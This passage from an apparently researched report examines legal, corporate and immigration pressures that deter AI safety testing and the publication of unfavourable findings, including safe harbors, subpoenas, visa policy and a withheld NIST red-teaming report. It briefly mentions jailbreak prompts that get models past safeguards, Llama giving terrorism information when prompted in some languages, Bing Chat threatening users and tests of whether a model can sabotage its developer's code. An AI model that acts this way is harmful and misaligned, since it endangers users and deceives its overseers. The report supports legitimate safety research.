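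People who delete the invitation never see the questions, so changing the question format cannot get answers from them. Explaining a disguised question in the invitation might persuade a few of them to take part, but most of the uncertainty in the Inside Higher Ed survey would remain even if every respondent had told the truth.

### Asking directly

Much of the error in existing surveys comes from vague questions, such as whether people "self-censor", and these are easier to fix than respondents' fear. A survey could instead ask researchers about the last time they obtained a result unfavourable to an AI system or its developer, and whether they published it in full, published it without the company's name, delayed it or never released it. This would distinguish findings that were softened from those that were never published, and it asks what respondents did rather than what they might do.

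The survey should then ask for reasons, from a list that includes doubts about the data, confidentiality agreements, the risk of helping attackers and a lack of interest from journals, as well as fear of a lawsuit, a lost grant or a refused visa. Respondents should be able to choose more than one. Those who choose both a threat and another reason could also say whether they would have published without the threat, although this question would have the same weakness as Bright Line Watch's question about an imagined 2025.

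Surveys that ask researchers about their last unfavourable result should ask the same questions about their last favourable one. If researchers failed to publish 40% of unfavourable results and 35% of favourable ones, most of the unpublished unfavourable results would probably have been left out for reasons unrelated to political or legal pressure. A survey that asked only about unfavourable results would make the whole 40% look like suppression.

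Surveys can also ask researchers about papers their colleagues withheld, since people may speak more freely about others. But if 50 researchers have heard about the same withheld paper, all 50 will report it, and the survey would have to ask for enough detail to recognise the duplicates. In a small field, that detail might identify the person who withheld the paper.

Identifiers let the organisers follow the same people from year to year and more easily stop anyone from answering twice. But if a survey asks for them, some of the people with most to report may not answer at all, as Carter found.

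## Legal risk for outsiders who test AI systems

General surveys rarely ask researchers exactly which penalty they fear. The possible legal threats to an outside tester, someone who evaluates an AI system without working for its developer or under contract to it, are specific enough to list. Employees and contracted evaluators face other limits, set by the agreements they sign. This section describes American law because many leading AI companies are based in the United States.

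### Five kinds of threat

In US courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins.

| Threat | What triggers it | What it costs even if the tester is in the right |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Breaking the company's terms of service, as the company interprets them | Subscription fees, and access for every other project that uses the account |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Using a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized | Legal fees, and the strain of a possible prosecution |
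| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Getting round a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work | Legal fees, which a court may order the loser to repay but need not |
| Defamation claim | Publishing a false statement of fact that harms a reputation | Legal fees, and often the disclosure of drafts and emails |
| Subpoena | Holding documents that may be relevant to a lawsuit, including someone else's | Time and legal fees to search for documents or object to the demand |

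The easiest step for a company is to suspend a tester's account, because it doesn't have to go to court. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, poses a more serious risk. Testers can be prosecuted under it, and a company can also sue them if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year.

A tester with a valid account who asks a chatbot for something the terms forbid probably does not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. But the Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorised under the Act, or whether only limits built into the software can.

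In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook after a written demand to stop. A tester who opens a new account after receiving such a demand from an AI company is therefore at greater legal risk than one who only broke the company's terms of service.

Section 1201 allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of any loss. Automated tests can send a model thousands of prompts. If a court treated each of 1,000 prompts as a separate act, the minimum damages would normally be $200,000.

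Defamation law gives a careful tester more protection. A large AI company would probably count as a public figure, so under *New York Times v. Sullivan* it would have to show that the tester knew a claim was false or seriously doubted that it was true. This is hard to show if the tester kept the chatbot's answers. Many states also have laws against lawsuits meant to silence critics, which let defendants end a weak case early and recover their legal fees.

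### What testers reported in 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and 22 colleagues, gives the fullest account of these fears among AI testers. It compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024. The leading companies' terms banned much of what safety testing involves, such as getting a model to bypass its safeguards or produce hate speech. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process for suspended users at only three of the seven: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

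They also knew of suspensions during public interest research at four companies, but withheld most details to protect the researchers. In one case that was already public, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted material. In its terms at the time, the company also warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

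Longpre et al. heard from colleagues that many researchers began testing only after someone else had, and then kept to the limits of the earlier work. This resembles Penney's account of chilling effects as conformity. Some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had an incentive to choose tamer subjects, such as attacks that produce text instead of images.

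The paper does not report how many people took part in the discussions, how many lost accounts or how many findings went unpublished. Everyone involved had chosen to do safety research, so the discussions left out people deterred by the legal uncertainty, as the paper acknowledges. The paper was also written to argue for more protection, which may have affected which experiences it included.

Its observation that most outside testing concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models could be checked against published research. Researchers can download Llama models and test them on their own computers without risking an account. Fear of suspension could therefore move research towards downloadable models and leave fewer findings about the others. But researchers also prefer downloadable models because they can examine the models' inner workings, so a count of papers would not separate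 the two motives.

### The failed request for a copyright exemption

US officials have formally examined whether section 1201 deters AI research. The U.S. Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions every three years, and its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing one for research on biased and otherwise harmful AI outputs. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision, adopted all of the Office's recommendations, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

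The Copyright Office thought the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but it doubted that section 1201 applied to what testers do. Someone who opens a new account after a ban still enters a valid password, so they have not bypassed an access control. Testers can stay within query limits by slowing down. A "jailbreak" prompt, worded to get past a model's safeguards, goes through the system the same way as any other prompt.

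The Office also concluded that an exemption would not help much, because companies could still ban testers. One study submitted as evidence left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. This omission is a documented gap in the research, but nothing suggested that section 1201 caused it. Southen opened two more accounts and finished his project, although Midjourney banned those too.

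Supporters of the exemption argued that section 1201 had a chilling effect of its own. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these requests, agreed. It also thought that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention. The Copyright Office replied that the supporters' statements were vague and that nobody had given a specific example of research that section 1201 had stopped.

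The lack of examples is weak evidence that nobody was deterred, since abandoned ideas seldom leave a record. The Office's point about causation is stronger, but it can mislead when several threats overlap. Suppose 20 researchers each face the threat of a lawsuit and the threat of a ban, and either threat alone would make them abandon a project. Removing only one threat would bring back none of the projects, so an official who examined each threat separately would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both would bring back all 20.

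The Copyright Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said that the refusal to exempt AI security research was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. Supporters of AI testing found some comfort in the Office's reasoning, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* shows. A tester sued under section 1201 could cite the Office's view that the law probably does not apply. But that view does not bind the courts, and it covers only the methods that supporters described, when used on online services.

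A new round of exemption requests began in 2026. The first comments from supporters are due on 7 December 2026 and those from opponents in February 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a successful request protects researchers for only three years at a time.

### Safe harbors in 2026

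A safe harbor is a legal protection or a company's promise that good-faith research won't be punished if it follows stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed two kinds for AI. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue testers who follow its disclosure rules. These rules usually require testers to report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for a period, often 90 days. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would promise not to suspend these testers' accounts and would let them appeal mistaken suspensions.

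Some companies already had safe harbors in 2024, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as break-ins to other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A safe harbor on those terms does little to reduce the fear of legal error, because the company that might sue also decides whether the protection applies. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear.

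In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers, launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of protections that organisations can offer to people who test their AI systems (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it also covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. A common text could spare testers from interpreting a different policy for every company. However, HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, and the framework helps only those who test the systems of organisations that adopt it.

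A company's promise also cannot prevent a prosecution. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It defines this as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which might not include testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing.

Only a law could require every company to offer the same protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, urged Congress to include AI services in a proposed safe harbor for research on social media. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for protection, but several companies said they would not change their policies until the government forced them to.

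### Why companies restrict testing

Companies have good reasons to forbid some of what testers do. A researcher and a criminal may send a chatbot the same request for malicious code, and the company cannot see why either wants it. If claiming to do research were enough to avoid suspension, criminals would claim it too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* acknowledges that distinguishing researchers from criminals is the main difficulty, and suggests that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

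Testing can also use the company's computers. The U.S. Copyright Office warned that circumvention could impose significant costs on AI services, especially if testers send many requests, and might make it harder to offer the public free or cheap access. Testers who download a model pay for their own computing, but the company pays when a tester uses a second free account to avoid a query limit.

Past abuse of access gives companies another reason for caution. Social media companies let researchers collect data fairly freely until the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users from an academic's app. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes how platforms restricted access afterwards. Platforms also had an interest in avoiding embarrassing research, so it is hard to know how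 much of the restriction was meant to protect privacy.

A published attack can reach people who lacked the skill to discover it, even if a foreign government already had it. Klyman and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that safety testing creates no additional risk, because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. The better answer is that a safe harbor can require testers to report flaws confidentially first, and remove protection from those who don't.

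These arguments justify limits on access and on publishing working attacks, but they do not justify letting a company punish someone for accurately reporting how often its safeguards fail. Broad terms are a problem mainly because they allow both the limits and the punishment. Even a company that never punishes accurate reports may deter testers who cannot be sure it won't. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely, yet many researchers still hesitated to test its models.

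### Cancelled studies of X

The social network X is an example of a company that sued a critic. In 2023, after Elon Musk bought it, X ended free access to its data for researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that it also told some of them to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month. In July it sued the campaign group CCDH, which had used data collected from the site to report a rise in hate speech. X accused CCDH of breaking its terms and the CFAA, among other things, but did not claim defamation, so it did not have to prove that the report was false.

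A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". By then CCDH had spent almost eight months defending itself. The organisation still went on to publish the chatbot tests of late 2025.

The effect on other researchers is harder to measure. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership group for people who study technology companies, surveyed researchers about their projects on X. Reuters reported that the researchers had cancelled 30 projects, suspended 47 and moved 27 to other platforms. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of data.

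The survey counted 104 projects, not researchers, and only 30 of them were cancelled outright. Others often retell this result as more than 100 researchers giving up the study of X for fear of a lawsuit, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* cites a version of that claim. Fear was only one of the causes. A university team that could not pay $42,000 a month would have had to stop even if it did not fear Musk.

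Repeating the survey after the dismissal might have helped to separate the effect of legal risk from that of data prices, because the ruling reduced the risk but left prices unchanged. If projects had resumed soon afterwards, that would have suggested that fear had played a part. The survey is still the closest precedent for AI testing, because AI companies can also change both the price of access and the legal risk. Anyone measuring the effect of a lawsuit by an AI company would need to record changes in access at the same time.

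### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was then in a legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company. A party to a US lawsuit can demand documents from people and organisations outside the case, who must then comply or object.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. The subpoena covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for California's AI safety law, SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog that had published a collection of critical documents about OpenAI, said that the company wanted to know about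 every journalist, congressional office and former employee with whom his group had discussed OpenAI's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as routine in litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group and whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. Those are reasonable questions about an organisation that has joined a legal dispute, but Kwon's explanation accounts for the demand for funding information better than the demand for messages about SB 53. It also applies less well to the Midas Project, which had not filed a brief. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", publicly criticised the company's conduct, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

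The subpoenas did not stop the two groups. Encode objected and, according to Calvin, handed over nothing; SB 53 still became law. Both men also described the demands publicly, which drew more attention to their criticism, as the theory of reactance would predict. But Johnston said insurers had since refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. Insurance against lawsuits matters a great deal to a small publisher of critical reports, so even an unsuccessful subpoena can make the next report riskier to publish.

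Other groups may have become more cautious. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that many nonprofit leaders would speak to it only anonymously, to protect their organisations from retaliation. The article also covered attacks on AI safety groups by David Sacks, a White House adviser, so the subpoenas may not have been the main reason. These leaders were still willing to talk to a journalist. Nothing in the episode shows that anyone withheld a test result, and most recipients of the subpoenas were campaigners rather than testers.

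### Threats against security researchers

People who look for flaws in ordinary software have faced legal threats for much longer than AI testers have. In *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover the field. ("Dissent Doe" is the pseudonym of the journalist who runs DataBreaches.net.) Among the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat, as had 55% of the journalists. Including threats to employers raised the figure for all respondents to 69%.

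Few of these threats reached a court. Among those who reported a threat to themselves or their employer, 69% had received a formal letter or demand, 17% a subpoena and 8% a lawsuit. After a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work, and the rest did. Sometimes an employer made the decision because it did not want to risk a lawsuit. One researcher who had delayed publication said that without the company "I wouldn't have had support to keep going".

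Threats from criminals led researchers to change their findings less often than legal threats did. After threats from criminals, some of them death threats, 85% of the researchers left their findings unchanged. Only six of the 25 respondents who had received threats of violence considered them credible, whereas a lawyer's letter comes from someone who can clearly sue. The percentages for criminal and legal threats describe different groups of people, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

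The 63% figure is not the share of people unaffected by threats. In a separate question, 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting, though this question included threats from criminals and respondents were not asked what had changed. One researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena reported no longer submitting anything under their own name, but could still truthfully answer that they had never retracted a finding.

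Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey on their own websites and on social media, and they warn that people who had received threats may have been more likely to answer. If those people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share of researchers who had received a legal threat would be about 35% instead of 52%.

The figure of 63% has a different bias, because the survey was addressed to people who still worked in the field. For example, if 100 researchers received legal threats, 20 gave up security research, and 63% of the remaining 80 left their work unchanged, only about half of the original 100 would have continued as before. The survey could therefore exaggerate how common threats are while underestimating how well they deter research. Of the researchers who responded, 62% had worked in the field for at least seven years, and only about 6% had started in the past two.

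Even if a survey reached everyone who had left, the share of threatened people who stand firm would not show how a more cautious researcher would react. Companies usually threaten people who have found something and are prepared to disclose it, and seldom threaten those who avoid risky subjects. The people who receive threats are therefore probably bolder than average.

All of this applies to AI testers, although the percentages may differ. Security researchers have had years to agree on disclosure rules, and the Justice Department's policy gives them some protection. AI testers have weaker protection and less experience of legal threats, which could make them easier to frighten. But they may receive fewer threats, since the best-documented penalty for testing AI systems is a suspended account.

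Some respondents who had never received a threat explained how they had avoided one. Several published anonymously or under their organisation's name, while others tried every means of contacting the company before publishing. These precautions do not necessarily keep information from the public. But one journalist who had never been threatened by criminals had "avoided writing about certain entities for fear of retaliation". A survey limited to threats would not have recorded this effect.

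## Immigration penalties for technology researchers

Technology researchers can face deportation by governments as well as lawsuits and account closures by companies. In 2025 the US State Department began to use its immigration powers against people who study or moderate online speech. A lawsuit over this policy has produced unusually detailed accounts of how technology researchers respond to such threats, though it concerns social media much more than AI.

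### From subpoenas to visas

The dispute is over what counts as censorship. By 2023, Republicans in Congress were arguing that academics who studied false information online helped platforms suppress conservative speech. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme on disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. The Observatory lost its funding and leaders under pressure from the inquiry and private lawsuits, and wound down in 2024, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), the main ruling in the later lawsuit over visas.

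The court took this account from a newspaper report. Stanford denied at the time that outside pressure had closed the programme, and said its founding grants were running out. If the pressure contributed, the damage went beyond self-censorship, because even researchers who were willing to publish lost the organisation that paid for their work.

The visa policy at first concerned foreign officials. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced it on 28 May 2025 as a restriction on those who censored Americans. An internal memo covered any foreign national "responsible for, or complicit in, censorship", along with their immediate family, but most of its examples were acts of state power, such as fining American platforms. In the first known use of the policy, in July, the State Department revoked the visas of a Brazilian Supreme Court justice and several colleagues over proceedings against former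 president Jair Bolsonaro.

On 2 December a cable to US consulates widened the policy. Bloomberg's *US to Boost H-1B Vetting Over Speech ‘Censorship’ Concerns* (2025) quotes its heading, which began "BE ON THE LOOKOUT". Officers were to search applicants' work histories, LinkedIn profiles and media appearances for involvement in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from harm. If they found any, they were to look for grounds to refuse the visa. According to WHMI's *State Department reportedly orders visa denials*, the cable covered every type of visa but called for special scrutiny of the H-1B, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The government acknowledged the cable in court but did not release it, so researchers had to rely on press reports to judge whether it covered them.

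Three days later the European Commission fined X about $140 million for breaking transparency rules. Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. On 19 December he determined that Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH, was deportable, and on 23 December he announced that he was barring Ahmed and four others from the United States. The four others were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rates news sites; and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps people who suffer online abuse. Only Ahmed lived in the United States, and a court quickly stopped the government from detaining him. Rubio said he was ready to expand the list "if others do not reverse course".

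The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) sued on 9 March 2026. It has about 500 members in 47 countries, including Ahmed's and Melford's organisations. On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy until the case is decided, but the two sides then disputed how much of it he had suspended. The court partly accepted CITR's reading on 1 October, and on 4 November it confirmed that the suspension included one more disputed paragraph, according to the docket kept by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents CITR. Anyone studying how researchers behave after a threat ends would therefore find it hard to date the end of this one.

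### What researchers reported

Boasberg's ruling cites sworn declarations by Brandi Geurkink, who runs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR); an anonymous research director known as Member A; and Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame. CITR's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) gives a longer account of seven anonymous noncitizens, Members A to G, but CITR's lawyers did not write it under oath.

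| What people reported | Who | Sworn? | Effect on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed away from CITR's September 2025 summit in Berlin, fearing they could not return | Several noncitizens living in the US, including Member A | Yes | None withheld, but fewer colleagues may hear of them |
| Would not put their names to CITR's report on the state of their field | Noncitizen members | Yes | Names missing, and perhaps some contributions |
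| Asked CITR to remove their names from its website | Several, including Member C | Yes | None |
| Moved their work away from sensitive subjects | Members A, B, C, D and F | No | Future findings never made |
| Censored their own writing | Briant | Yes | Possibly withheld, but no particular finding mentioned |
| Decided to delay forthcoming work during any trip abroad | Member E | No | Findings delayed |
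| Held no public events for a new book on disinformation | Member D | No | Published, but less widely known |

None of these people describes withholding a completed finding from the public. Member E comes closest, but would only delay publication until safely back in the United States. Briant's self-censorship could mean leaving out a result or choosing milder words.

The more serious loss is research that never began. Five of the seven anonymous members changed what they worked on, usually to something they thought was more politically neutral. Member F, who worked on children's online safety and had developed a university course on it, also left the country.

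Member B's case is less clear-cut. Member B is a data scientist who builds tools that detect coordinated manipulation on social media, and now avoids mentioning in talks that the tools could help to identify misinformation. The tools may work as well as before, but the journalists who need them are less likely to learn about this use, an effect that a count of publications would miss.

The policy also affected US citizens, whom the government cannot deport. Rebekah Tromble, a Northeastern University professor and co-founder of CITR, worried that her research would draw attention to her noncitizen students. According to the complaint, she stopped much of her work on misinformation and harassment and turned down at least half a dozen speaking invitations. Matias turned away a foreign scholar who had outside funding and wanted to study young people's mental health, AI and social media. A study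 that used citizens as an unaffected comparison group would therefore underestimate the chilling effect.

Matias sits on CITR's board, so his article about Blake and the complaint in the lawsuit are not independent evidence, though this does not make his account wrong.

### The legal test for a chill

To sue in a US court, a person must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. This requirement is called standing, and fear alone does not satisfy it. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs said that the Army's surveillance of civilian political activity chilled their speech. The Supreme Court held that a "subjective" chill was no substitute for actual harm or a specific threat of it.

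The Court took a similar view in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the source of the phrase "self-inflicted injuries". Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups believed the government might be intercepting their calls to foreign contacts, and some had paid to travel to meet them in person. Because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending", the Court refused to treat the money they had spent to avoid it as an injury.

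Boasberg did not decide whether any individual researcher met this test. He considered whether the policy had injured CITR as an organisation, and found that it had made CITR's ordinary work harder. CITR had fewer contributors and lower attendance, and its meetings had become less useful because many members no longer signed in or kept a record of what they discussed.

He then considered whether the members' fear had a basis. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, they could point to actual enforcement. Rubio had acted against the leaders of two CITR member organisations for work much like the members' own, and had promised to add more names.

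The government objected that the members had chosen to withdraw, so their choices, not the policy, had caused the harm. Boasberg thought this had "some force". But an injury still counts if it comes from other people's predictable reaction to government action. Here, Rubio had publicly told people in the field to change course, and the members did so by withdrawing.

CITR also had to show that it had spent resources to keep its work going. It planned to replace its annual summit with two, one in the United States and one abroad, so that nobody would have to cross the border, which would cost tens of thousands of dollars more. It also shelved workshops on data access because its staff were busy advising worried members.

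This test leaves out the fear of retaliation that no one has concretely threatened. CITR asked the same judge, Boasberg, to order the government not to retaliate against people who took part in the lawsuit. He called the concern "understandable" but refused because, with the policy suspended, the remaining danger was of possible future unlawful acts rather than a concrete threat. A researcher who keeps quiet because of that danger is still self-censoring, even though the law does not recognise the injury.

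Counting deportations would be even less informative. As Boasberg observed, the policy does its harm by making people avoid anything that might lead to removal proceedings. If every noncitizen gave up research the government disliked, there would be nobody to deport, and the policy would look unused.

### The government's case

The government described the policy as a narrow response to foreign governments that censor Americans. It argued that CITR had wrongly combined the May 2025 memo, which concerned only visas, with Rubio's finding against Ahmed, which was an individual decision. Boasberg rejected this mainly because of the State Department's own statements. Rubio had written that the decision about Ahmed was based on "the same foreign policy objectives" as the visa policy, and a senior official had told Congress that Ahmed was one of the policy's targets.

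If the government was right about the policy's scope, many researchers had misunderstood it. The government's lawyer told the court that someone who advocated content moderation but had no ties to a foreign government had "nothing to fear from this policy". When Boasberg asked how that was consistent with the cases of the five people named in December, the lawyer replied that the government did not have the full records of those decisions and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by them.

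The government could have pressed this point further. HateAid is an official "trusted flagger" under the European Union's Digital Services Act, reporting possibly illegal posts to platforms, and Ballon sits on an official German advisory council on the same law. Breton, as a commissioner, had written to Elon Musk about X's duties under the act. Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States, and he considered Breton's situation "at most a closer case". But he found no such power behind the work of the researchers and nonprofit leaders. A CCDH report does not limit an American reader's freedom to speak, even if CCDH wants European regulators to act on it.

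The government also argued that the policy targeted conduct rather than speech, and that courts should defer to the executive on immigration. Boasberg found that the policy probably penalised one side of a public debate, because a noncitizen who wanted platforms to moderate less had no comparable reason to worry. He thought the policy was unlikely to survive even the lenient standard the government proposed.

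The government dismissed the evidence of a chilling effect as "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning fear supported only by the members' own word. It also argued that the policy did not regulate CITR, that none of CITR's members was in removal proceedings, and that an organisation cannot create an injury by spending money to oppose a policy it dislikes. Boasberg answered that CITR was spending money to repair its own programmes, not to campaign.

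Finally, the government asked why, if the policy was so harmful, CITR had waited from May 2025 until March 2026 to sue. Boasberg replied that the threat became much clearer in December. That reasonably answers the charge of delay, but it complicates CITR's account of what caused the chill.

### Which threat caused it?

The Berlin summit took place in September 2025, three months before the cable and the action against Ahmed. CITR had stopped holding events in the United States that summer. By then, the government had announced a policy aimed at foreign officials and used it on Brazilian judges. Some members may have guessed that the policy would spread to researchers, as it later did. But they may also have feared immigration enforcement in general, which had been in the news for months.

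The complaint describes masked agents arresting noncitizens over their speech and alleges that this worsened the policy's effect. Reason (2025) describes another lawsuit, filed by FIRE on behalf of Stanford University's student newspaper, alleging that noncitizen students censored themselves for fear of arrest and deportation. The court refused to dismiss that case, holding that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged standing (*Stanford Daily v. Rubio*, 2026). At that stage, a court asks only whether the allegations would be enough if true. The students were worried about speech in general, though, rather than work in content moderation, so a noncitizen could have stayed home in 2025 without having heard of the technology policy.

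The research changes in the complaint are also hard to date. The complaint describes the members' situation as of March 2026 and attributes it to the policy as a whole, without saying who changed subject before December. If most of them changed after the cable appeared, that would support CITR's explanation, but if most had already changed by the summer, general fear of deportation would be a better explanation.

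### How much the accounts prove

CITR chose the people who gave evidence and had no reason to look for members who had carried on as usual. It also opposes the policy and needed to show an injury. These are strong reasons not to treat the accounts as typical. But lying in a sworn declaration risks prosecution, and a noncitizen who gives one in a case against the immigration authorities takes a further risk.

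The sworn accounts seem more careful than the unsworn ones. According to the complaint, Member A would resume public work with CITR if the policy ended. In the declaration, as Boasberg summarises it, Member A would be "substantially more likely" to do so. On CITR's report on the field, however, the complaint makes the weaker claim. It describes members as "reluctant" to give their names, while the ruling, citing Geurkink, says that they declined. Geurkink was describing other people's decisions, so she is a weaker witness to motive than Member A or Briant.

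Nobody had cross-examined the people who gave these accounts when Boasberg ruled. The May 2026 hearing lasted about an hour and consisted of lawyers' arguments, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio District Court*. At that stage, he had to decide only whether CITR was likely to win, and a few credible accounts could be enough for that, regardless of how many researchers the policy had affected.

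The complaint allows a rough estimate of how many of CITR's noncitizen members in the United States changed something because of the threat. About 30 to 40 members are in this group. If it includes all seven anonymous members and their accounts are accurate, the share is between 18% and 23%. That is a minimum, because CITR's lawyers also interviewed people who were too frightened to appear even anonymously, and the maximum is unknown.

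Even the minimum applies only to CITR. Its members joined a group that defends researchers against governments and companies, which suggests that they work on contentious subjects and pay attention to threats. They may also be braver than average. Noncitizens outside such groups who study less contentious subjects, such as spam filters, might never have noticed the policy.

### Does the policy reach AI safety researchers?

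Neither the May memo nor the published parts of the December cable mention AI evaluation. An AI researcher's exposure depends largely on what they test. Testing whether a chatbot gives teenagers advice on self-harm is very close to trust and safety work, and CCDH, which ran such tests, is among the policy's targets. However, the official explanation for the action against Ahmed concerned CCDH's reports on vaccines and social media, not its chatbot work. Testing whether a model can sabotage its developer's code is much further from any activity the policy lists.

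Opponents of the policy interpret it broadly. In *Defending Researchers*, a message to a mailing list of internet researchers, Briant warns that the policy is vague enough to include people who study algorithms. CITR's statement on the lawsuit, Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026), says that the policy hurts the public's ability to understand the impacts of AI. Briant and CITR both have an interest in describing the threat as broad. Boasberg also worried that the policy had no clear limit, but he was referring to the field of content moderation.

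Vagueness could still deter people whom the government never intended to target. "Compliance", one of the terms in the cable, could mean checking for fraud at a bank or preparing an AI company's safety reports for regulators. A worker who cannot see the full cable has to guess which it means and faces a severe penalty for guessing wrong.

Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are based on where people studied, not their citizenship, so they include immigrants who have since become US citizens and whom this policy cannot affect. They also cover AI research in general, and the share of noncitizens among people who test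 AI systems for safety could be higher or lower.

AI has a large foreign-born workforce, so immigration threats could be powerful in the field, but not all of these researchers are exposed to penalties related to content moderation. A Chinese citizen who designs faster training methods has many reasons to worry about a visa, as the China Initiative showed, but content moderation is probably not one of them.

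An applicant's past jobs may matter more than their current one. The cable instructed officers to read applicants' work histories, and people move between social media companies and AI companies. Someone who used to work on a platform's trust and safety team and now tests AI models for dangerous knowledge of biology could fail the check because of the earlier job. Withholding a finding about an AI model would not remove that job from their record, though it might help them avoid attention. The policy therefore gives them much more reason to keep their name off a paper or turn down an interview than to withhold a bad result.

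## Findings held back inside companies, evaluators and government bodies

Employees of AI companies, contracted evaluators and government testers see failures that outsiders cannot, but they rarely decide alone whether to publish them. A manager, a client or a senior official can hold a finding back, so the person under pressure may not be the researcher. The table groups the best-documented cases by apparent motive.

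| Apparent motive | What stayed out of public view | Who held it back | Did it appear later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | A US government report on 139 ways round AI safeguards | Officials, reportedly | Only through the press |
| Fear of retaliation | Criticism of OpenAI by former staff | The staff, who risked losing equity | Some of it, after OpenAI released them |
| Reputation | Research on AI's economic harms | OpenAI, according to people close to the work | Unclear |
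| Reputation | An explanation of Bing Chat's threats to users | Microsoft | No |
| Trade secrets | Most of the key evidence on how fast Anthropic's models are improving | Anthropic | Conclusions only |
| Security | Two flaws in an OpenAI agent | OpenAI and government testers, until the repair | Yes |
| Unclear | US government reviews of AI models in 2026 | White House officials, reportedly | Unclear |

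### The unpublished NIST report

In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence invited researchers to attack several AI products at a security conference in Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 Wired investigation, reports that about 40 people took part and found 139 new ways round the products' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when prompted in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Participants also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use, so the results were awkward for the agency as well as the companies.

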